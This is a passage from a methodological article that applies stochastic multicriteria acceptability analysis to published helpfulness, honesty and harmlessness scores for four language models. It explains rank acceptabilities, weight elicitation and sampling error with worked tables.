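This standard error is largest when p is one half. With the 10,000 draws that Deniz and colleagues used for *aiXamine*, it is at most 0.5 percentage points. Tervonen solves the formula for the number of draws and finds that 9,604 are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. This number does not depend on how many criteria there are.

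A small sample of weights can give the wrong leader. In the worked example, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first about five percentage points more often than GPT-5 mini, but with only 100 draws, the two would appear in the wrong order in roughly a quarter of runs.

Estimating a model's central weights takes more draws, because only the draws in which the model ranks first count toward the average. Tervonen divides the required number by the model's share of first places. For Qwen3.5-27B, which ranks first under 2.6 percent of weights, this raises the number from 9,604 to about 366,000. The simulation still takes little computation, since it only reuses the published scores. The free R package *SMAA* does the calculations.

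### Definitions of the indices

Let f(w) be the chosen distribution over weight vectors. The rank acceptability of model i for rank r is the share of the distribution under which the model takes that rank:

bᵢ(r) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w at which model i has rank r

First-rank acceptability, bᵢ(1), is the figure that analysts quote most often. The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put the model first:

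cᵢ = (1 / bᵢ(1)) ∫ w f(w) dw, over all w at which model i has rank 1

A model that never comes first has no central weight vector. The pairwise winning index compares two models and ignores the rest:

p(i, k) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w at which Sᵢ is greater than Sₖ

where S is the combined score. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* credits this index to Leskinen and colleagues (2006). In a simulation, each integral is simply a count or an average over the draws.

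### The worked example

With three criteria and weights drawn uniformly, the analyst does not need the simulation. A model's share of the weight vectors equals its share of the triangle's area, which can be calculated exactly with simple geometry.

Two models tie along a straight line through the triangle. If the line cuts off a corner, it removes a share of the area equal to the product of the fractions it cuts from the two edges that meet there. For example, a line through the midpoints of both edges removes a quarter of the triangle.

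Gemini 3 Flash outranks GPT-5 mini near the helpfulness corner. On the edge between helpfulness and honesty, it leads by 6.5 points on helpfulness and trails by 1.2 on honesty, so it ranks higher until the weight on honesty reaches 6.5 / 7.7, or 0.844. On the edge between helpfulness and harmlessness, it ranks higher until the weight on harmlessness reaches 0.246. The product of these two weights, 0.208, is the share of the whole space in which it outranks GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash also beats the other two models everywhere in this region, so it comes first under 20.8 percent of the weights.

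Claude Haiku 4.5 outranks GPT-5 mini in a region at the harmlessness corner that extends along 0.597 of one edge and 0.728 of the other and covers 43.5 percent of the triangle. Closest to the corner, Qwen3.5-27B outranks Claude Haiku 4.5 along 0.270 and 0.097 of the same two edges, or 2.6 percent of the triangle. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore ranks first in 40.9 percent of the triangle, and GPT-5 mini ranks first in 35.7 percent.

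The next table, calculated from the published scores, adds the central weights. Each region is a triangle or a combination of triangles, so its average weights can be calculated from the corner points.

| Model | First-rank acceptability | Central weight on helpfulness | Central weight on honesty | Central weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
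| GPT-5 mini | 35.7% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.6% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The central weights show what kind of user each model suits. GPT-5 mini suits someone who puts nearly half the weight on honesty, while Qwen3.5-27B suits someone who cares almost only about resistance to jailbreaks. Readers can compare the rows with their own priorities without choosing exact weights.

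Each row is only an average of the weights at which a model comes first. Claude Haiku 4.5 also comes first with weights of 0.55 on helpfulness, 0 on honesty and 0.45 on harmlessness, which are very different from its central weights. If the scores are exact and combined as a weighted sum, a model always comes first at its central weights, because they are an average of weights at which it leads. Tervonen notes that this can fail for scoring rules that aren't linear.

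### Lower ranks and head-to-head comparisons

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest first-rank acceptability, but GPT-5 mini ranks first at equal weights, where it leads by 0.13. Equal weights are one point in the triangle, while first-rank acceptability counts all the points and ignores the size of the lead at each. The full set of rank acceptabilities, also calculated from the published scores, separates the two models further.

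| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 24.7% | 34.4% | 0% | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.7% | 41.6% | 22.6% | 0% | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 48.0% | 2.93 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.6% | 20.0% | 25.3% | 52.0% | 3.27 |

GPT-5 mini is a better compromise than Claude Haiku 4.5. It ranks first or second under 77 percent of weights, compared with 66 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and has a better average rank. Gemini 3 Flash is the kind of extreme option Lahdelma and Salminen had in mind, since it ranks first under a fifth of the weights and last under almost half.

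The zeros in the fourth column are exact. A zero from a simulation would be weaker evidence, because random draws can miss a small region. Only eight of the 24 possible orders of the four models occur in the triangle, and one of the eight covers about 0.02 percent of it. That order would appear twice on average in a run of 10,000 draws, and about one run in nine would miss it. Corrente and colleagues similarly warn that one option may beat another in every draw and still lose at weights that the sample didn't include. The analyst can settle such cases with a dominance check or a linear program.

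Each pairwise winning index is the share of weights under which the model in the row outranks the model in the column.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 43.5% | 65.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.5% | – | 79.2% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 20.8% | – | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.6% | 22.6% | 48.0% | – |

GPT-5 mini beats each of the other models under more than half of the weights. A model's average rank is 1 plus the sum of its rivals' indices against it in this table. For GPT-5 mini, that is 1 + 0.435 + 0.208 + 0.226, or 1.87.

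A model that outranks another under most weights can still rank below it at equal weights. Gemini 3 Flash outranks Qwen3.5-27B under 52 percent of weights, but Qwen3.5-27B has the higher combined score at equal weights, 83.5 to 82.5. Because the combined score is linear in the weights, a model's score at equal weights is also its average over the whole triangle. Qwen3.5-27B therefore has the higher average. It wins slightly less often, but by larger margins, because it leads by 29.2 points on harmlessness.

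#### Turning the shares back into a ranking

Some evaluators will want to reduce the rank acceptabilities to a single order. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe two common ways to do this. One sorts the options by average rank. The other, maximum acceptability, assigns each option a different rank so that the sum of the acceptabilities is as large as possible. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to rankings of countries, describes a third method based on the pairwise winning indices. In the worked example, this third method gives the same order as the average ranks.

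These methods don't agree with each other on the four models, or with the simpler methods.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
| First-rank acceptability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Average rank | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
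| Maximum acceptability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |

All four methods put GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the top two places, but they split evenly on which comes first and on the order of the other two models. An evaluator who used SMAA only to produce a new ranking would therefore avoid choosing weights but would have to choose how to summarize the results, which also affects the ranking. The tables of shares are more informative than any of these rankings.

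### Adding and removing rivals

GPT-5 mini outranks Claude Haiku 4.5 for 56.5 percent of weights but comes first less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, because of Gemini 3 Flash. Wherever Gemini 3 Flash comes first, GPT-5 mini outranks Claude Haiku 4.5, so Gemini 3 Flash takes first places only from GPT-5 mini. The same thing can happen in elections where each voter names one candidate and two similar candidates split the vote.

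The table shows the first-rank acceptabilities after removing each model in turn, calculated from the published scores.

| Model removed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 35.7% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.9% | 56.5% | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 56.6% | 20.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.9% | – | 34.4% | 2.6% |
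| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.5% | 35.7% | 20.8% | – |

Without Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini has the highest acceptability by a wide margin, even though its scores and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 are unchanged. Qwen3.5-27B comes first under only 2.6 percent of the weights, but would come first under more than a fifth of them if Claude Haiku 4.5 were removed. A low share may only mean that a model has a slightly better rival with similar strengths.

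Adding models can have the same effect. Suppose GPT-5 mini's developer released a second version that scored one point lower on helpfulness and one point higher on harmlessness. The new version would rank first under 10.4 percent of weights, and GPT-5 mini's share would fall from 35.7 to 26.3 percent. Leaderboards often include such closely related models. For example, five of the top 20 models in the *aiXamine* paper belong to the Qwen3.5 family.

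Adding the 11 leading *aiXamine* models that can't come first at any weights would not change any model's first-rank acceptability, but it would change the shares for the lower ranks.

A pairwise winning index depends only on the scores of the two models it compares, so it doesn't have this weakness. A report that gives first-rank acceptabilities should therefore list the models compared and give the pairwise index for the top two.

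#### When rescaling lets a weak model matter

That protection depends on a fixed scale. The criteria in the worked example are all percentages, so a new model can't change how far apart two others are. Some evaluators instead rescale each criterion so that the lowest score among the models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Tervonen warns that a new option can then greatly change the endpoints of the scale and therefore the acceptabilities.

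Rescaling the four models in this way would give first-rank acceptabilities of 45.1 percent for GPT-5 mini, 32.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.7 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-4o, an older model, can't come first because Gemini 3 Flash dominates it on these criteria. But adding it would stretch the harmlessness scale, on which it scores 51.4, and shrink the differences between the other models on that scale. Claude Haiku 4.5's first-rank acceptability would then fall to 12.5 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's would rise to 42.2 percent.

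### Why acceptability is not the probability of being best

Papers on SMAA often call rank acceptability a probability. Pelegrina and Pelissari do this, and *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* does too. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide to the method for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, describes the results as "ranked probabilities" that are simple to interpret.

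The word is accurate in the narrow sense that Claude Haiku 4.5 would have a 40.9 percent chance of ranking first if someone picked weights at random from the uniform distribution. But people don't choose their priorities at random. A hospital that has settled on its weights has one point in the triangle, and at that point Claude Haiku 4.5 either ranks first or doesn't. The 40.9 percent figure is also calculated as if the scores were exact, so it doesn't account for the chance that further testing would reverse the order.

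It is also not the share of users who would prefer the model. For that, the distribution would have to match how real priorities vary, but a uniform distribution is used when there is no information about them. A uniform distribution also includes many weightings that few people would choose. *Uniform Distributions over a Simplex*, a technical report, gives a formula for the probability that every one of n criteria has a weight above some minimum a, which is (1 − na)ⁿ⁻¹ when na ≤ 1. For nine criteria and a minimum of 0.05, this is 0.8 percent. More than 99 percent of the weightings in a uniform sample for *aiXamine*'s nine services would therefore give at least one service a weight below 0.05.

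A low first-rank acceptability is also a poor reason to reject a model. Tervonen suggests treating options with a value near zero, for example below 5 percent, as inefficient. Qwen3.5-27B would fall below that threshold, but it is the best of the four models for a user who puts 90 percent of the weight on harmlessness and 10 percent on helpfulness.

The shares also depend on how the evaluator divides up the criteria. Suppose the evaluator replaced the harmlessness criterion with two tests on which every model got the same score as before, and drew uniform weights for the resulting four criteria. Harmlessness would then have half the weight on average instead of a third. The table gives the first-rank acceptabilities for this case and for splitting each of the other criteria, calculated from the published scores.

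| Criterion split in two | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 35.7% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| Helpfulness | 25.3% | 34.4% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| Honesty | 31.4% | 50.8% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmlessness | 65.9% | 22.1% | 5.1% | 6.9% |

Three different models lead, depending on which criterion the evaluator splits. These figures are not probabilities of being best, because listing the same test twice changes them without adding evidence about which model to choose.

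In a study of lifts for a high-rise building, Tervonen compared ten designs on six criteria, four of which measured waiting and journey times and were strongly correlated. If the weights had been drawn uniformly, those four would have received two thirds of the total weight on average. To keep passenger service from dominating, the study set a minimum weight of 0.1 each for cost and floor area.

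## Deciding which weights are plausible

Analysts can exclude weights that nobody would defend by setting a minimum for each criterion, as in Tervonen's lift study. They can also allow only weights close to the published ones, fix the criteria's order of importance, write profiles for particular users or ask people about their priorities. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, a case study of the obesity drug rimonabant, covers four kinds of information about weights: none, a range, a ranking of the criteria and specific values.

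### Limits on the weights

The next table uses the scores that Deniz and colleagues published to give first-rank acceptabilities in the worked example under different limits on the weights. In each row, every weight vector that meets the condition counts equally.

| Weights allowed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.9% | 35.7% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
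| Each at least 0.1 | 42.9% | 47.5% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Each within 0.10 of one third | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Each within 0.05 of one third | 37.2% | 62.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmlessness at least as high as each other weight | 92.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Honesty at least as high as each other weight | 21.7% | 66.2% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Helpfulness at least as high as each other weight | 8.8% | 40.9% | 50.2% | 0% |

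The choice of limits can decide which model ranks first. If an evaluator puts safety first, Claude Haiku 4.5 leads for 92.0 percent of the remaining weights. If an evaluator puts usefulness first, Claude Haiku 4.5 leads for 8.8 percent and Gemini 3 Flash leads for half. Both priorities are common, and an evaluator can apply either one without specifying any numbers.

A band of weights around the published ones suits an evaluator who has reasons for those weights but doesn't consider them exact. The evaluator needs to justify the band's centre as well as its width. A band around equal weights favours GPT-5 mini because that model leads at equal weights. If nobody had a reason for choosing equal weights, narrowing the band only makes the result look more certain.

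People can rank criteria by importance more easily than they can give exact weights. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes how to sample weights that match a ranking. The analyst draws a weight vector uniformly and sorts it so that the largest weight goes to the most important criterion. To apply upper and lower limits, the analyst draws vectors uniformly and discards any that break them.

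Some analysts replace the sample with a single vector of weights. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys these "surrogate" weights, which analysts generate from limited information because people struggle to state exact trade-offs. A common choice is the rank-order centroid, the average of all the weights that fit the order. For three criteria, it gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With these weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first whenever harmlessness is ranked highest, and GPT-5 mini comes first whenever honesty is. If helpfulness is ranked highest, GPT-5 mini comes first when harmlessness is second, and Gemini 3 Flash comes first when honesty is second.

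A profile is a weight vector for one kind of user, such as a hospital or a software company. Deniz and colleagues wrote six. Profiles are easy to understand, but each is usually the evaluator's guess about what that kind of user wants. Using one profile for all hospitals also means assuming that they have the same priorities.

Evidence about how people use a model can replace some of the guesswork in choosing weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of harm by how often that type comes up in real use. In its example, refusal rates for sexual content and for violence and extremism are similar, but after the adjustment, users' exposure to sexual content is about ten times as high because requests for it are more common. Weights should also reflect severity. Requests for help with a terrorist attack are rare,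 but fulfilling one could do more damage than writing thousands of explicit stories.

#### Minimum scores

Some priorities are easier to express as a limit on the scores than as a weight. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, propose a way to choose a language model for an AI agent by its energy use, cost and speed. Their method first removes any model that breaks a hard rule, for example on data protection, or that is too unlikely to finish the task. It then removes dominated models, and uses weights only if more than one model is left. A user who puts all the weight on cost therefore can't choose a model that is too unreliable for the job.

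In the worked example, a minimum harmlessness score of 80 would exclude Gemini 3 Flash whatever the weights, and GPT-5 mini would then come first most often. Setting a minimum score is also a value judgement, and it is a blunt rule because it excludes a model that scores 79.9 however well that model does on everything else.

### Swing weighting

If someone says that harmlessness is twice as important as helpfulness, it isn't clear what weights they want. They may be thinking of the difference between a dangerous model and a safe one, even though all the models being compared are about equally safe.

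The UK government warns against this in its guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have a low weight in choosing between them. The guide tells analysts to use swing weighting, in which people judge the "swing" from the worst to the best available score on each criterion:

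1. Find the worst and best scores on each criterion among the options.
2. Ask which of these swings matters most, and give it 100 points.
3. Ask how much each other swing matters in comparison. One that matters half as much gets 50 points.
4. Rescale each criterion so that the worst score is 0 and the best is 100, and use the points as weights.

Among the 20 leading *aiXamine* models, scores range from 67.2 to 94.4 for helpfulness, 58.4 to 83.9 for honesty and 47.4 to 99.5 for harmlessness. The swings from lowest to highest are 27.2, 25.5 and 52.1 points. Suppose an evaluator rates the importance of these swings at 100 for harmlessness, 60 for helpfulness and 50 for honesty.

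To use these judgements with the original percentage scores, the evaluator has to divide each by the size of its swing. This gives weights of 0.36 for helpfulness, 0.32 for honesty and 0.32 for harmlessness, and GPT-5 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.4 points. If the evaluator skipped the division, harmlessness would get a weight of 0.48 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would lead by 1.6 points. The leader would change even though the evaluator's priorities had not, because skipping the division counts the wide range of the harmlessness scores twice.

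#### How much helpfulness would you give up?

Another way to apply this idea is to ask how many points of helpfulness you would give up to raise harmlessness from 47.4, the worst score among the 20 models, to 99.5, the best. If the answer is x, then x points of helpfulness are worth 52.1 points of harmlessness, so the weight on harmlessness divided by the weight on helpfulness is x / 52.1. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows which of the four models ranks first for each value of x when only these two criteria count.

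| Points of helpfulness given up | Weight on harmlessness | First |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 17.0 | Below 0.246 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 17.0 to 35.2 | 0.246 to 0.403 | GPT-5 mini |
| 35.2 to 140.7 | 0.403 to 0.730 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| More than 140.7 | Above 0.730 | Qwen3.5-27B |

Equal weights correspond to an answer of 52.1 points. Someone who starts from Gemini 3 Flash's helpfulness score of 94.4 would have to accept a score of 42.3, at which a model refuses more than half of the harmless requests in the tests. Many people who consider equal weights moderate would probably refuse that trade. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first only if the answer is larger than the full range of the scale.

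The question has to state the range of harmlessness scores it covers, because the same answer can select different models. Among the four models in the worked example, that range is only 29.2 points. An answer of 20 points selects GPT-5 mini if the question covered the wider range and Claude Haiku 4.5 if it covered this narrower one. Siraj and Barbati make a similar point about their own weights, which refer to the range among the models still under consideration. That range changes with the length of the task, so they advise setting weights separately for each type of task.

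Swing weighting also treats every point on a scale as equally valuable. The UK guide accepts this for a simple exercise and recommends more elaborate value curves where returns diminish. Harmlessness may well need such a curve, because raising the score from 97 to 99 removes two thirds of the remaining failures, and an operator with millions of users could value that far more than a rise from 50 to 52.

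When the participants can't agree, the guide has analysts record the disagreement and test whether it affects the outcome. In its worked example, option A beats option C 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 percent and lowering two others by five percentage points each puts C ahead 83 to 82.5.

### Inferring weights from choices

People can also compare whole models, and the analyst can infer the weights from their choices. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* favours this method, called indirect elicitation, because asking for weights directly assumes that people understand how the weights affect the result.

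Suppose a company has used two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4o scores 94.4, 77.5 and 51.4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 67.2, 74.9 and 70.5. If the company prefers Claude 3.5 Haiku, its weights must make that model's 19.1-point advantage on harmlessness count for more than its deficits of 27.2 points on helpfulness and 2.6 on honesty. In the triangle of possible weights, 36.3 percent of the area meets this condition. The next table, calculated from the published scores, gives the first-rank acceptabilities of the four newer models for each of the two preferences the company could have.

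| Older model preferred | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.8% | 7.0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 52.1% | 32.6% | 0% |

Asking the company which model it prefers is easy and tells the evaluator a lot about its weights, but the inference is sound only if the preference rests on these three qualities. If the company preferred Claude 3.5 Haiku for its tone or price, the evaluator would wrongly attribute that preference to a concern about jailbreaks.

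People can also say how strong their preferences are. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (Corrente, Greco and Zappalà, 2024) builds on a method in which a person orders cards for familiar options from worst to best and puts blank cards between them to show larger gaps. In the paper's example, someone ranks four regions of a country, with five blank cards in some gaps and two in others. A linear program then finds that weights of 0.471, 0.176 and 0.353 best reproduce the spacing. Other weights may fit almost as well, so Corrente and colleagues sample from all the compatible ones. They also allow for a person who isn't sure how many blank cards to use.

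An evaluator could ask a language model to play the part of each user, which is faster than asking people, but would need to check the resulting weights against real people before using them in a leaderboard. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this kind of role-play for hospital planning with models from the Qwen3.5 family. When the simulated staff discussed their ratings, the differences between their roles could disappear or reverse. When they chose between pairs of plans, the choice depended largely on which plan came first. Details of the plans helped to predict the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role.

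### From preferences to a distribution

Limits say which weights are possible, but treat all of those as equally likely. An evaluator who thinks some are more plausible than others needs a distribution, and the usual choice is the Dirichlet. For weights w₁ to wₙ its density is proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × wₙ^(αₙ − 1)

where each α is a positive number that the analyst chooses. If A is the sum of the αs, the average weight on criterion i is mᵢ = αᵢ / A, and its standard deviation is

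√(mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (A + 1))

The ratios between the αs set the centre of the distribution, and their sum sets how tightly the weights cluster around it. In the symmetric form, all the αs are equal, and their common value is the concentration. With three criteria, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.24 at concentration 1, where the distribution is uniform, and 0.08 at concentration 10.

The choice of concentration can change which model comes first most often. At concentration 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first 40.9 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 35.7 percent. At concentration 10, GPT-5 mini comes first about 56 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 44 percent. GPT-5 mini would not come first 95 percent of the time until the concentration reached about 1,900, which keeps each weight within about one percentage point of a third. These figures are calculated from the published scores.

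Saint-Hilary, Cadour and colleagues (2017) treat the sum A as the strength of people's confidence in the weights they gave. Suppose a panel chooses weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.3 for honesty and 0.4 for harmlessness, which rank Claude Haiku 4.5 first. It comes first about 87 percent of the time if A is 100, but only a little over 60 percent of the time if A is 10. Few panels could say which value better describes their confidence, so an evaluator should try several values of A.

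A distribution can also describe differences between people. Tervonen, Pignatti and Postmus (2019), in *From Individual to Population Preferences*, fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the individual weights of 560 participants in a study of treatment benefits and risks. With a similar distribution for users of language models, a model's first-rank acceptability would estimate the share of users whose priorities favour it. The fit needs checking, because a Dirichlet distribution with every α above 1 has a single peak. If half of the users cared mainly about harmlessness and half mainly about helpfulness, such a distribution would put most of the weight vectors in the middle, even though few users had weights there.

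#### Using tentative preferences

*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* derives the distribution from a person's comparisons between options. It separates definite preferences from tentative ones, such as a general leaning towards one model over another. In its simplest version, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sample weight vectors that agree with all the definite preferences.
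2. Average them to get a reference vector.
3. Give each sampled vector a probability that falls with its distance from the reference vector.
4. Choose how fast the probability falls, so that the vectors that also agree with the tentative preferences get as much of the total as possible.

The distance rule fixes a fault in a 2016 method, which could give very different probabilities to two almost identical weight vectors. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, who developed the new version, tested it in 1,000 simulated problems by checking how well it recovered an artificial decision-maker's preferences. Every distribution they used for that decision-maker had a single peak, as their method assumes, so the simulations don't show how it would handle a divided group.

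### Why uniform weights are not neutral

Drawing weights uniformly sounds impartial, but it has strong consequences. With n criteria, the chance that a given criterion gets more than half of the weight is

0.5ⁿ⁻¹

When weights are sampled uniformly, a given criterion gets more than half the total weight in 25 percent of draws if there are three criteria, but in only 0.4 percent if there are nine. It is quite ordinary for a user to care about privacy more than everything else combined, but only one in 256 uniform draws over the nine *aiXamine* services represents that view.

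Listing a subject's tests separately also raises the subject's total weight, as the earlier split of the harmlessness criterion showed. If the evaluator separately listed the three jailbreak tests behind the harmlessness score, the average total weight on harmlessness would rise from a third to three fifths, and the chance that it exceeds one half would rise from 25 to 69 percent. A developer of safety tests could increase safety's influence on such a ranking just by publishing more tests.

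Rescaling the scores changes what "uniform" means. With only helpfulness and harmlessness, uniform weights on the percentage scores put Claude Haiku 4.5 first most often (32.7 percent), while uniform weights on the swings of the 20 leading models put Gemini 3 Flash first most often (38.5 percent).

Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, found a related bias in a method for sampling how much people value each score on a criterion. The method draws random values, sorts them and assigns them to the scores in order. If most of the options have low scores, the sampled curves rise steeply at first and then level off. If most have high scores, the curves rise slowly at first and then steeply. Dias and Vetschera got both shapes from the same random numbers, so the shape came from the list of options, not anyone's preferences.

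#### Drawing weights in two stages

The remedy for uneven numbers of tests is to draw weights for broad groups first and then divide each group's weight among its tests. If the first draw gives the privacy and fairness group a weight of 0.20, and a second draw splits it 60 to 40, the group's two services get 0.12 and 0.08. The next table shows the effect on the three *aiXamine* groups.

| Group | Services | Average weight, one stage | Average weight, two stages | Chance of over half, one stage | Chance of over half, two stages |
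|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 4 | 44% | 33% | 36.3% | 25% |
| Security and robustness | 3 | 33% | 33% | 14.5% | 25% |
| Privacy and fairness | 2 | 22% | 33% | 3.5% | 25% |

With two-stage draws, splitting a criterion into identical tests no longer changes the results. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's first-rank acceptability stays at 40.9 percent when the evaluator replaces harmlessness with two identical harmlessness tests.

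The evaluator still has to choose the groups. *aiXamine* puts Over Refusal in the safety and reliability group, where two-stage draws would give it an average weight of one twelfth. An evaluator who treated it as a measure of helpfulness, and made helpfulness a fourth group, would give it an average weight of one quarter. Evaluators can give reasons for weighting helpfulness equally with safety, but not for giving a subject more weight because it has more tests, so it is better to argue about the groups than about the number of tests.

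### Eliciting weights or sampling them

Analysts disagree about whether to sample weights at all. On one view, the weight on harmlessness is a value judgement that someone has to make, and no experiment can reveal the correct one. Averaging over the possible values makes sense for a model's true failure rate until more testing reveals it, but averaging over every possible weight produces a figure that reflects nobody's values. Under the UK guide, which follows this approach, stakeholders and experts set the weights together in a workshop and use sensitivity tests for whatever they can't settle.

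The case for sampling weights is that a public leaderboard's readers disagree about priorities, and usually nobody has asked them for theirs. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* samples weights for this reason, to keep one evaluator's preferences from deciding how countries rank. Boresta and colleagues note that in practice people often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed. Describing which priorities favour which model is fairer than that because it leaves the choice to the reader.

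Those who prefer elicitation can reply that sampling still requires a judgment about which weights are plausible. Choosing a uniform distribution means assuming how common different priorities are, as the nine-service example shows, and readers are less likely to notice that assumption than a printed list of weights. If nobody has asked the users about their priorities, the evaluator could do so, and a single comparison between two familiar models may be enough to narrow the range of plausible weights.

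Defenders of sampling reply that elicitation has to stop at some point and that people's answers are rarely exact. Several sets of weights usually fit the same answers, and *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* calls picking one of them arbitrary. Dias and Vetschera add that sampling is useful even when precise weights could be obtained with enough time and effort, because it shows which conclusions don't depend on that precision and where more information would help.

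Average weights can also hide differences that matter to the decision. Boresta and colleagues compared plans chosen using average weights with plans chosen to do as well as possible under the worst plausible weights. The choices differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient clinics and in 5 of 6 for emergency departments. The weights came from simulated staff, so the exact counts mean little for real hospitals. Still, a group that agreed on its average weights could disagree about the plan.

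Much of the dispute depends on who is making the decision. A hospital buying a model should work out its own weights, because it has priorities, people who can state them and responsibility for the result. Knowing what share of all possible weights favors a model is of little use to it. The publisher of a leaderboard can't work out weights for thousands of unknown readers, and any one panel it consulted would impose its values on the rest. It can still rule out weights that no reader would hold, sample the others in a way that doesn't reward extra tests, and show separate results for readers who put helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness first. In the worked example, each of those three groups would see a different model ranked first.

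## Comparing weights with the evaluator's other choices

The crossing weights and acceptabilities so far are calculated as if the scores were exact. But the evaluator also decides how many prompts to use, which test to use for each quality, who or what judges the answers, and how to combine the results. Each of these choices can change the ranking, and some change it more than any moderate change in the weights does.

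### Sampling error

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Its standard error has the same formula as that of a simulated share, with the model's pass rate as p and the number of prompts as N. GPT-5 mini answered 65.9 percent of the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, so its score there has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

Over Refusal averages OR-Bench with three other tests, which have 350, 450 and 971 prompts. Based on the test scores Deniz and colleagues published, the average has a standard error of 0.52 points for GPT-5 mini and 0.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.91. At equal weights, Over Refusal makes up a third of the combined score, so this error alone gives the difference in combined scores a standard error of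 0.30 points, more than twice GPT-5 mini's lead of 0.13.

Harmlessness probably adds more error than helpfulness. Nearly all the published scores for PAIR, one of the three jailbreak tests, are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts. If so, each prompt changes the combined score by 0.11 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have taken the lead by resisting two more attacks. Honesty adds less error because most of its tests have thousands of questions. With all three criteria, the standard error of the lead is about 0.6 points, and the chance that GPT-5 mini is really ahead at equal weights is about 58 percent.

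These figures would change if the evaluator compared the two models' answers to the same prompts. A prompt that both models find easy, or both find hard, tells us nothing about which is better. If b prompts are passed only by the first model and c only by the second, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The *aiXamine* website publishes results for each prompt, so a reader could do this calculation. If the two models' errors on Over Refusal had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard error of 0.30 would fall to 0.26, which is still twice the lead. Testing more prompts would also reduce the standard error, but cutting it from 0.30 to half the lead would take about 20 times as many prompts, or more than 60,000 for Over Refusal alone.

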